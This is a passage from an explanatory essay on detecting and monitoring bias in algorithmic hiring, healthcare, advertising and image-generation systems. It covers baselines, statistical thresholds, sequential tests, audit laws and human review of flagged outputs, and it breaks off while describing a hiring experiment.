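Statisticians call the first error omitted-variable bias and the second included-variable bias. Jung (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, proposes a method that addresses both when the decision-maker has a clearly measurable aim. Applied to the promotion model, it would work like this:

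1. Estimate how well each employee would perform if promoted, using all the available information.
2. Compare men and women with the same estimate, without adjusting for anything else. The manager's rating now counts only as far as it predicts performance.
3. Calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect the result to change the conclusion.

Jung tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that traditional statistical tests of discrimination can give misleading results. The method clearly improves on adjusting for every variable in the database, but it still depends on measuring the decision's aim correctly. If a company measures performance by managers' ratings, any bias in those ratings will carry over into the baseline.

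### When the records are wrong

In the screening example so far, the employer knows exactly who is qualified. Suppose instead that the figure of 180 qualified women comes from the employer's records, which wrongly list another 45 qualified women as unqualified. The model recommended none of the 45.

| | According to the records | In reality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qualified women | 180 | 225 |
| Qualified women recommended | 135 | 135 |
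| True positive rate for women | 75% | 60% |
| Women needed to match the qualified pool | 150 | 178 |

Because the records wrongly mark some qualified women as unqualified, the monitor reports that the model finds three in four qualified women, the same as for men, when it actually finds three in five. This is worse than having no records, because a missing figure would at least prompt someone to look for it. The model's errors are also likely to overlap with those in the records, since a model trained on them learns to reject the kind of women they wrongly mark as unqualified. The model therefore appears fairer as it follows the records more closely.

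Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants would expose the prejudice behind the records only if the interviewers don't share it. A work sample that assessors mark without knowing the applicant's sex would be a better check.

### Health costs and health needs

The best-documented case of this problem comes from US healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

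The scores were supposed to identify patients with the greatest health needs. Databases don't record need directly, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The scores were fair by that standard because they were calibrated for cost. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the scores were not calibrated for illness. In health records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

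Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors made Black patients less likely to receive care. The algorithm correctly predicted the lower spending, which hospitals then treated as a sign of better health.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure shows how large the disparity was, but a new algorithm wouldn't necessarily achieve it, because the simulation used patients' actual health. The researchers also trained three algorithms on the same data to predict different things:

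| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, even though the algorithms did not use race. The last algorithm was better at the stated purpose of finding sick patients, but worse at finding expensive ones.

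Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors had seen the scores, so this doesn't show how they would have chosen without them.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the developer and researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

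After the study, a University of Chicago initiative began helping health systems check their own algorithms. Its director says in UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* that it hardly needed to seek out clients. The initiative published its method as a guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), which calls the problem "label choice bias" and describes it as the most common cause of bias its authors have encountered. They found similar mismatches in lending, where the data contain income but not creditworthiness, and in policing, where the data contain arrests but not crimes committed.

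The guide's main advice is to write down what the algorithm should ideally predict, then compare this with what it does predict. Routine accuracy checks can't replace that step, because they test the model against the flawed target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved cost as a reliable measure. Once someone has listed alternative targets, software can help compare them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool that does this using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

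### Image generators

When someone asks an image generator for a picture of a doctor, there is no applicant pool to compare the result with. An operator could instead match the present workforce, so that pictures reflect the world as it is, but it would have to decide which country's workforce to use. It could match the world's population, in which case about six in ten doctors would look Asian. Or it could show men and women equally often, on the view that a request that doesn't mention gender gives no reason to favour either.

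Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, with both an equal split and US employment statistics. They generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, using five gender-neutral phrasings such as "a headshot of a judge", and classified the faces with software. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the software on 48. Overall, 76.4% of the pictures showed men.

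The women's shares in the 20 occupations average almost exactly 50% in the US workforce, so the two baselines give nearly the same overall result. They differ for individual occupations:

| Occupation and model | Women in pictures | Women in US workforce | Gap from workforce | Gap from equal split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Construction worker, all four models | 0–3% | 4% | −4 to −1 | −50 to −47 |
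| Pilot, three older models | 12–20% | 9% | +3 to +11 | −38 to −30 |
| Pilot, newest model | 2% | 9% | −7 | −48 |
| Teacher, newest model | 55% | 74% | −19 | +5 |
| Scientist, all four models | 1–18% | 48% | −47 to −30 | −49 to −32 |

The pictures of construction workers roughly match the workforce but are far from an equal split. The pictures of teachers are split roughly equally but are far from matching the workforce. The pictures of scientists fail by both standards, so an operator could correct them without first deciding which standard is fair.

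Whether the models improved also depends on the baseline. Between the oldest and newest versions, women's average shortfall relative to their share of the workforce shrank from 27 percentage points to 20, but the average distance from an equal split stayed at 29 points.

A workforce baseline also depends on the occupational category chosen. Gupta and Brown used 48% women for scientists, a category that covers the life, physical and social sciences. But women make up about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. If users who ask for a scientist mostly have a physicist in mind, the share of women in the best of the four models' outputs is close to the right baseline.

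The same applies to race. The software classified 59% of the faces as white, and Gupta and Brown conclude that no model was substantially diverse "by any reasonable measure". But 59% is close to the white share of the US population (about 58% in the 2020 census), though far above the world's. Latino faces made up 6% of the pictures, compared with about 19% of Americans, so the models still did not match the US population as a whole.

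### Gemini and later models

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 had received some who were Black or Asian, and pictures of America's founders were similarly inaccurate. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It began to restore the feature that August with a newer model. A varied set of faces is a defensible default for "a doctor", but the baseline for a request about a particular time and place is the mix of people who were there.

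Newer models still produce strong stereotypes when users don't specify gender. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested 12 occupations and found that chief executives and software developers were mostly shown as men, while nurses and librarians were mostly shown as women. Only teachers came close to an equal split, and an equal split would under-represent women compared with the US teaching workforce. OpenAI's GPT-image-1 did somewhat better than Stable Diffusion in a test by Gupta and Brown. About two-thirds of its pictures showed men, compared with 84.5% for the older models on the same five occupations, but the test used only 100 pictures and one prompt phrasing.

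Changing the prompt can replace one extreme with another. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), xAI's Grok-2 image model drew only male chief executives with an ordinary prompt and only female ones with a prompt designed to control for bias. It drew only female nurses with both prompts. Each result is based on ten pictures, but the change from 0% to 100% female chief executives is too large to attribute to chance. A monitor that checked only whether women were under-represented would have counted the all-female set of chief executives as a success.

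Users may have another baseline in mind. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared five image models with German employment statistics and asked people to judge how biased the pictures were. The standard measures agreed only partly with people's ratings. An operator that wants its pictures to seem fair to users should therefore both calculate the gap and ask them.

### Age and gender together

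An image generator could show equal numbers of men and women and still make nearly all the women young. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) looked for this pattern in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women appeared younger than men in every collection. Among celebrities on the film database IMDb, whose real ages are known, women were 6.5 years younger on average.

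The researchers compared Google's pictures of people in different occupations with the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. In service and production industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. The census doesn't publish age and gender together for each occupation, so the researchers compared whole industries and couldn't identify which occupations Google's pictures misrepresent.

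They also asked GPT-4o mini, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, to write 34,560 CVs for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. The women in these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model scored the CVs out of 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and the increase for each year of age was about 0.04 points larger for men, or roughly one point over 30 years. That difference could matter in a close ranking but would rarely move a weak applicant ahead of a strong one.

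The invented CVs are the more worrying result, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a CV might not notice that it has understated her experience. The baseline is also unusually easy to choose here, because the census shows no general age gap and equal treatment would produce none, so the difference is a distortion by either standard. But the researchers generated the CVs in June 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

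### Which disagreements facts could settle

Many disputes about baselines are partly factual. Admissions records can show whether women applied to more competitive departments, and later performance can show whether a manager's rating means the same for women as for men. Medical records can show whether equally sick patients cost the same to treat.

In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 459 Americans searched Google for either pictures of occupations or unrelated things such as apples. Their guesses about the age of an occupation's workers were 5.5 years lower, on average, after finding a picture of a woman in that occupation than after finding one of a man. If pictures affect beliefs this readily, an operator can't treat its choice of baseline as harmless. But the experiment doesn't establish whether the operator should show today's workforce accurately or avoid reinforcing its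 imbalances.

That choice depends on what people think pictures are for. An employer faces a similar question of values when unequal schooling makes women less likely to have a qualification. People can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the employer should look for another way to fill the job or leave the problem to schools. Deciding who gets extra healthcare also requires a value judgment. Data can show which patients have the most chronic conditions and which are most likely to need emergency treatment, but someone still has to decide which group should come first.

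## How large a disparity should trigger review

Once an organisation has chosen its groups and its baseline, it has to decide which gaps to investigate. That depends on how large a gap is and how likely it is to be more than chance. A gap can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

### Size and certainty

The table compares the screening example with a much smaller employer and a much larger one:

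| Applicants recommended | Gap | Impact ratio | z | Women missing, compared with the men's rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 of 100 men, 15 of 40 women | 12.5 points | 0.75 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 50% of 100,000 men, 49% of 40,000 women | 1 point | 0.98 | 3.4 | 400 |
| 500 of 1,000 men, 152 of 400 women | 12 points | 0.76 | 4.1 | 48 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The large employer easily passes the rule, yet luck would produce its one-point gap less than one time in a thousand. The difference comes from the standard error, which halves whenever the number of applicants quadruples. With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, so statisticians separately assess practical significance, which is whether a gap is large enough to matter.

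Many schemes require both, as Bommasani and colleagues did when they counted positions with adverse impact. Under that standard, only the screening example in the last row needs a review.

The large employer's result is harder to dismiss than it looks from the ratio, because its one-point gap affects 400 women, while the small employer's gap affects five. A one-point gap barely changes any one woman's chances, but an easy correction that helps 400 people may still be worth making. An organisation that runs a model at this scale should consider the number of people affected as well as the rate. It should also set the smallest gap that triggers review separately for each task. A five-point minimum might suit hiring but would miss a disparity like Airbnb's, which was only 2.7 points.

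A confidence interval shows both the size of a gap and how uncertain the estimate is. For the small employer, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 30 points, so the data are consistent with no disparity or a very large one. For the large employer, it runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points, which rules out both no gap and a serious one.

Organisations that require a gap to be both large and statistically significant still have to specify how to combine the two tests. In the screening example, the interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. Suppose the employer tolerates gaps of up to ten points. This gap would trigger review if the rule covers any significant gap whose estimate exceeds ten, but not if the whole interval must lie above the tolerated level, as in Amazon's procedure. The stricter rule makes sense before an expensive response, but a gap's failure to meet it is a poor reason not to examine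 the model.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when the system is fair. If an employer runs an independent test on each week's applications, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

On average there would be 2.6 false alarms a year for each pair of groups. An employer that compares ten pairs can expect 26.

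Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, makes false alarms less likely because each test shares data with the earlier ones. The chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weekly tests is still about one in three. That chance keeps rising as monitoring continues, and a false alarm is eventually certain.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the planned tests. With 52 tests, each must be significant at about the 0.1% level, which requires a z of 3.3 instead of 1.96. If the employer in the screening example received 1,000 applications from men and 400 from women every week, the smallest gap that would raise an alert would increase from about 5.8 percentage points to 9.7. A true gap of six points would then have about one chance in ten of raising an alert in a given week, instead of one in two.

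Factories have long used control charts for a similar problem. The operator plots the gap each week around a centre line and investigates any point more than three standard errors away, which in this example is about 8.9 points. A stable process crosses those limits about once in 370 weeks, or seven years. To catch smaller gaps that persist, the operator can also investigate a run of, say, eight weeks on the same side of the line, or keep a running total of the deviations. Each extra rule adds some false alarms. The centre line should be the organisation's chosen baseline rather than the model's past average.

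### Testing by betting

Sequential tests allow an organisation to check its results as often as it likes and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough, without raising the overall chance of a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one through a gambler who suspects that a system is unfair. Applied to the screening model, the game works like this:

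1. The gambler starts with $1.
2. Before seeing the model's next pair of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman, she chooses a stake between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the model favours men, and a negative one is a bet that it favours women. She can use everything she has seen so far.
3. She sees the decisions, counting a recommendation as 1 and a rejection as 0, and multiplies her money by 1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result).
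4. If she has at least $20, she declares the model unfair. Otherwise she goes back to step 2.

With a constant stake of 0.25, the first five pairs might go as follows:

| Pair | Man | Woman | Multiply by | Money |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Recommended | Rejected | 1.25 | $1.25 |
| 2 | Recommended | Recommended | 1.00 | $1.25 |
| 3 | Rejected | Recommended | 0.75 | $0.94 |
| 4 | Recommended | Rejected | 1.25 | $1.17 |
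| 5 | Recommended | Rejected | 1.25 | $1.46 |

If the model recommends men and women at the same rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1 whatever stake she chooses, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality shows that someone who starts a fair game with $1, and can't go into debt, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however many times she checks her money. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1%, she would wait until she had $100.

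If the model is unfair, her money tends to grow. At the rates in the screening example, 50% and 38%, the best constant stake is 24% of her money. With that stake, her money grows by about 1.5% per pair and typically reaches $20 after about 200 pairs. In practice she doesn't know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues start it at zero and adjust it after each pair based on the results so far, never staking more than half her money. Detection therefore takes longer. When the numbers of men and women differ, she can bet on the difference between their average results in each batch.

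The researchers also proved a limit on the average wait. If Δ is the true gap and α the accepted chance of a false alarm, the average number of pairs is at most a constant multiple of:

(1 ÷ Δ²) × log(1 ÷ (αΔ²))

Halving the gap therefore makes this limit a little more than four times as high.

The game so far tests only whether a gap exists, so given enough data it will raise an alarm over a gap of one percentage point. To set a minimum size, the gambler subtracts the tolerated gap from the difference before each bet and plays two games at once, one for each direction of bias. She now needs $40 in either game to raise an alarm, instead of $20, because either game could produce a false one. Subtracting the tolerance also slows detection. With a true gap of 12 points and a tolerance of five, only seven points count towards her winnings, and the wait is roughly three times as long. This is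 probably the best way for a continuous monitor to require both a large enough gap and strong enough evidence.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating a conventional test on each new batch without correction sometimes detected unfairness sooner, but only with a false alarm rate of about 50% or more. They also tried a correction that halves the permitted false alarm rate with each batch. This limited false alarms when conditions were stable, but usually took longer than betting to find a real gap. Betting also kept its guarantee when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, as might happen after a bad update. They did not compare betting with other sequential tests, so their results are stronger evidence against uncorrected testing than for betting in particular.

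The method guarantees detection only if a gap persists, so it may miss one that opens for a month and then closes. An employer with dozens of vacancies also needs to follow many streams of decisions at once. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) addresses this problem and gives each stream its own account, starting at $1. A simple way to combine such accounts is to average them, since the average of several fair games is also a fair game. If one of 50 accounts reached $1,000 while the others stayed near $1, the average would be about $21, enough for an alarm.

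Some organisations prefer an estimate of the gap to an alarm. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish monitors whose interval very probably contains the true gap at any given moment from monitors whose intervals very probably all contain it throughout the run. The weaker, single-moment guarantee is enough for a team that reads its dashboard once, on a date it chose in advance, but a team that watches the dashboard and acts the first time the interval excludes zero needs the stronger one.

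Neither kind of monitor can predict how a system will behave in the long run. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a survey of fairness monitoring over time, monitoring without assumptions about how conditions will change is easy for a finite series of outcomes but impossible for an infinite one.

### Real gaps in small groups

Every step that reduces false alarms also makes real gaps easier to miss, especially in small groups. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 50% for men and 38% for women. With 100 men and 40 women, a test at the 5% level would detect the gap only about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an employer would need about 470 men and 190 women. For a five-point gap, it would need about 2,700 men and 1,100 women.

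Many employers will never have that many applicants for one job. If they require statistical significance before reviewing a disparity, they will rarely investigate anything, and the groups with the fewest members will get the least protection. Calling the small employer's result "no significant difference" is also misleading, since its interval includes gaps of up to 30 points. A monitor should report that result as "not enough data", and report a model as within tolerance only when the whole interval lies inside the tolerated range.

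The employer can also accept weaker evidence for small groups. Testing at the 20% level instead of 5% would double the chance of detecting the gap between the 100 men and 40 women, from about 25% to 50%. It would also quadruple the false alarms, which is reasonable if each alarm leads to an hour of reading applications, but not if it leads to withdrawing the model.

### New York City's audit law

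Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to get an independent bias audit every year since July 2023 and publish the impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no response to a low one, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early period, calls the audits "disparate impact studies" instead, because they measure only one kind of bias and cover few protected groups.

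Publication could still pressure employers, since applicants, journalists and lawyers can read the figures. But this pressure gives employers with low ratios a reason not to publish, and the city has done little to stop them from withholding the figures. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. For the same 32 companies, the comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The city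 has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Better enforcement would lead more employers to publish their ratios, but it would not require anyone to act on them.

Missing group information can also make published ratios look better than they should. Suppose an audit finds that a tool selected 50% of men and 164 of 400 women (41%), a ratio of 0.82. If another 200 women had not stated their sex, and the tool selected 60 of them, the true rate for women would be 37% and the ratio 0.75. A rule that set a minimum ratio would therefore also need a rule about missing data.

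### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado came closer to a full trigger. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, written in 2023, would have applied to life insurers that use outside information such as credit scores, shopping habits or social media activity, or models built on it. They would have tested their decisions every year in these steps:

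1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
2. Compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. The insurer may adjust for the type and size of the policy and for the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level.
4. Stop if the difference is less than five percentage points.
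5. Otherwise, find out which outside information contributes to the difference, and correct it.

A parallel test for prices required further work if a group's premium differed significantly from that of white customers and was at least 5% above the average for the same amount of cover. Under these rules, the small employer in the table above would stop at step 3 and the large one at step 4, while the employer in the screening example would continue to step 5.

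The last step is much less careful than the ones before it because the draft set no minimum for the difference being tested. The insurer would fit two statistical models of its decisions, one with estimated race and one without, and compare the weight of each piece of outside information in the two models. If the weight differed at all, the draft treated that information as unfairly discriminatory. But adding race to a statistical model will change nearly every weight at least slightly, so, read literally, the draft would have required insurers who reached this step to correct almost all of their outside information.

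Errors in the race estimates could also have moved an insurer across the five-point threshold. The draft specified a version of BISG that adds first names. An error as large as the one Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found with a similar method would turn a true gap of four points into a measured gap of nearly six.

Colorado has not adopted the test. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing such testing in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but the division said it expected later reports to include it. The division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026, and the exemption now lasts until the state adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The exemption also covers car and health insurers. Insurers therefore have an example of a trigger that considers both the size of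 a disparity and how certain it is, but no evidence of how the trigger performs.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department did produce results. Its measure, variance, is the share of an advertisement's showings that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. If women received half of the showings in the eligible audience but 60% of an advertisement's showings, the variance by sex is 10%. The settlement set limits of 5% and 10% and required a rising share of advertisements to stay within each. Guidehouse reported these figures for advertisements with more than 1,000 showings:

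| Limit on variance | Required by April 2023 | Required from December 2023 | Achieved, May to August 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets allowed for chance indirectly, by excluding advertisements with fewer than 300 showings and letting some of the rest exceed the limits. This was sensible because, if each showing were independent, an unbiased advertisement with 300 showings would exceed 5% variance by sex about 8% of the time by chance. With 1,000 showings, that falls to about 0.2%, which may be one reason the targets were higher for advertisements with more showings.

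Meta's settlement applied its test to the whole collection of advertisements, so a disparity in a single advertisement did not require an investigation. The targets also counted every advertisement equally, however often it was shown. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, estimated the possible effect of this equal counting, using nearly 33,000 political advertisements as a stand-in for those covered by the settlement. If the 19% of advertisements allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race were the ones shown most often, they would account for 79% of all showings. There is no evidence that Meta chose its exceptions this way, but the targets would not have prevented it. The researchers recommend separate targets for advertisements with few showings and those with many.

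Imana and colleagues also tested Meta's system by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products and services such as golf, a hair product and insurance. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing so that the system would correct its delivery. They used half of the pairs to measure variance by race. Variance exceeded 10% for all 18 of these advertisements without the correction and was below 10% for all 18 with it. The experiment probably makes the system look somewhat more effective than it is, because the researchers couldn't see the eligible audience and estimated it from the average delivery of the corrected advertisements. Across all the pairs, corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%.

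A further experiment suggests that the binding targets made a difference. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, Black users made up 43% to 44% of its audience. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no correction. They tested only one advertisement, three times under each label, but the difference is large and consistent.

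### Setting thresholds by cost

None of these schemes comes with a reason for setting its threshold at 0.8, five points or 10%. A better basis for choosing one is to weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed disparity. A false alarm takes up investigators' time and may lead a nervous manager to change a fair model, which carries legal risks in the United States. A missed disparity deprives applicants of jobs, loans or homes, and the harm grows the longer the system runs and the more people it assesses.

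Let p be the probability that a gap is real and that the organisation could correct it. Let C be the cost of responding and H the harm that the response would prevent. Responding is worthwhile when:

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose an investigation costs $20,000, suspending the model costs $150,000, and either would prevent $200,000 of harm if the gap is real. The employer should investigate when the probability that the gap is real is above 10%, but suspend the model only when it is above 75%. These figures are invented, and lost opportunities are hard to price. But for almost any plausible figures, an investigation is much cheaper than a suspension, so it needs much less evidence to justify it.

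A test's significance level doesn't give the probability that a flagged gap is real, because that also depends on how common real gaps are. Suppose an organisation monitors 100 models and ten of them have a real gap. A test at the 5% level that detects 80% of real gaps will flag eight of those ten models, plus four or five of the 90 fair ones. About 64% of its alarms will be real, which is enough to justify investigating a model but not suspending it. On the same data, a test at the 1% level would find about six of the real gaps and raise about one false alarm, so about 87% of its alarms would be real.

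A single line can't serve both purposes. If the organisation sets it low enough to prompt investigations, it will suspend too many fair models, and if it sets it high enough for suspensions, it will investigate too few unfair ones. It can avoid this with several tiers. For the employer in the screening example, they might look like this, with the gambler's money as the measure of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence of a gap above five points | Response |
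|---|---|---|
| Watch | $5 (at most a 20% chance of a false alarm), or too little data to rule out a large gap | Collect more data and run a counterfactual test, but leave the model alone |
| Investigate | $20 (at most 5%) | A named person looks for the cause by a fixed date |
| Suspend | $100 (at most 1%), and the investigation has found no good reason for the gap | Stop using the model for that job until someone corrects it |

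If the employer tests for bias in both directions, it should double these amounts, as in the tolerance version of the game.

The top tier needs more than stronger statistics, because a gap that certainly exists may still be justified. The employer should also consider what would replace the model. If its recruiters used to choose 35% of women and the model chooses 38%, returning to the recruiters would leave women slightly worse off. However, if a gap appears immediately after an update, the employer needn't wait for an investigation, because it can easily restore the previous version.

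Tiers could also become an excuse for delay, with an uncomfortable result staying on "watch" for years. A time limit would help. After three months, for example, the employer would have to show that the gap is within tolerance or start an investigation, even if the evidence is still weak.

An organisation that sets its own review thresholds has to investigate the false alarms, while the disparities it misses mostly harm the people it turns down. It will therefore tend to set the thresholds too high, which is the strongest reason for a regulator or court to set at least the lower ones.

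## What happens to flagged cases in human review

Flagged patterns and flagged single outputs belong in separate queues. An alert that the screening model recommends too few women concerns 400 applications, and perhaps no single decision among them is clearly wrong, so it should go to analysts who can change the system. A single output that looks wrong, such as a rejection letter that mentions the applicant's age, should go to case reviewers, who can reverse the rejection or rewrite the letter but usually can't change the model.

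The case queue and the pattern queue depend on each other. If case reviewers correct the same error 30 times in a month, someone should enter it in the pattern queue, or they will keep having to correct it. Analysts can rarely find the cause of a pattern from totals alone, so they have to read some of the cases behind it.

### Choosing cases that explain a pattern

The simplest method is to draw a random sample from both groups. Reading only the rejected women's applications is a common mistake. If 20 of 50 rejected women took a career break, that figure means little until the analyst knows how many rejected men and recommended women did.

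Matched pairs make the comparison more precise. The analyst pairs a rejected woman with a recommended man who has similar experience and qualifications, then looks for what else differs between them. Because both people are real, the comparison can reveal an input that nobody thought to vary in a counterfactual test. Matching on a biased input, such as a manager's rating, would hide that input's effect.

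Analysts can also read the applications whose scores fall close to the cut-off. If many women sit just below it, an input with a small effect on scores may account for much of the gap. Neither these cases nor appeals are typical of all rejections, though. Appeals come only from people who knew they could object and thought it worth the effort. They are still useful because applicants often have information that can correct the model's errors, such as a misread foreign degree.

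Any explanation drawn from the flagged cases is only a hypothesis. If career breaks seem to be the cause, the analyst can rerun the model on every application with the breaks removed and measure how much of the gap remains.

### The arithmetic of a case queue

A case queue usually starts with a detector, often another model, that flags outputs for people to read. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

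| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| All outputs | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 8% of the flags are correct. Harmless outputs are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones, even though the detector isn't especially bad. Reading every flagged output at five minutes each takes about 91 hours, more than two weeks of one person's time. A reviewer who sees eleven false alarms for every real problem may well start approving outputs without reading them properly.

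A stricter detector would give reviewers fewer flags to read. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs but caught 70% of harmful ones, reviewers would have about 170 flags, 41% of them correct, and would finish in 14 hours. But the detector would miss 30 harmful outputs instead of 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each output does.

The detector can also be biased. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful outputs concern older people, and the detector catches 12 of those and 78 of the other 80. It catches 90% of harmful outputs overall, but only 60% of those concerning older people. An operator should compare the detector's error rates by group, as it would for the system the detector checks.

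### Order, random checks and second readings

If the team has only 40 hours, it can read 480 of the 1,089 flags. If it reads them in order of arrival, it would expect to find about 40 of the 90 harmful outputs. If the 300 flags with the highest detector scores include 60 harmful outputs, the team would expect to find about 67 by reading those first.

The review team should order flagged cases by how soon the decision becomes irreversible, as well as by score. A questionable rejection for a job that closes on Friday should come before a worse one that the employer can still reverse next month. The team should also set aside some hours for flags chosen at random, because a detector that is poor at recognising harm to older people will keep ranking their cases too low.

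Nobody reads the unflagged outputs unless the organisation samples them. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 would take another 83 hours, and there is about a 90% chance that the sample would contain none of the ten harmful outputs the detector missed. Finding none would still suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 300 harmful outputs had gone unflagged. If the detector had really missed 500, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. Random audits are therefore good for showing that a detector misses many harmful outputs, but poor for estimating the number when it misses few. Reviewers find more misses in the same time if the organisation samples more heavily from outputs that score just below the detector's cut-off.

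Blind review removes information that could sway the reviewer. A reviewer judging whether an applicant is qualified doesn't need the name or photograph, but one judging whether a letter stereotypes women has to know that it describes a woman. In both tasks, the reviewer can record a judgement before seeing the model's. This takes longer but gives the organisation an independent opinion.

A second reviewer catches some of what the first misses. If one reviewer recognises 80% of the harmful outputs in the queue, the detector and reviewer together find 72 of the original 100. A second reviewer with the same skill would raise this to about 86 if the two made unrelated mistakes, but would take another 91 hours. In practice, both will tend to miss the same difficult cases. Having someone reread a random tenth of the queue takes only nine hours and shows how often reviewers disagree, although reviewers,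 like grading models and human raters, can agree and still be wrong.

### Experiments with biased advice

An employer that leaves the final decision to a person usually assumes that this person will notice and correct biased advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read descriptions of four jobs and had four minutes per job to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all similarly qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant had therefore chosen two candidates of one race and one of the other.

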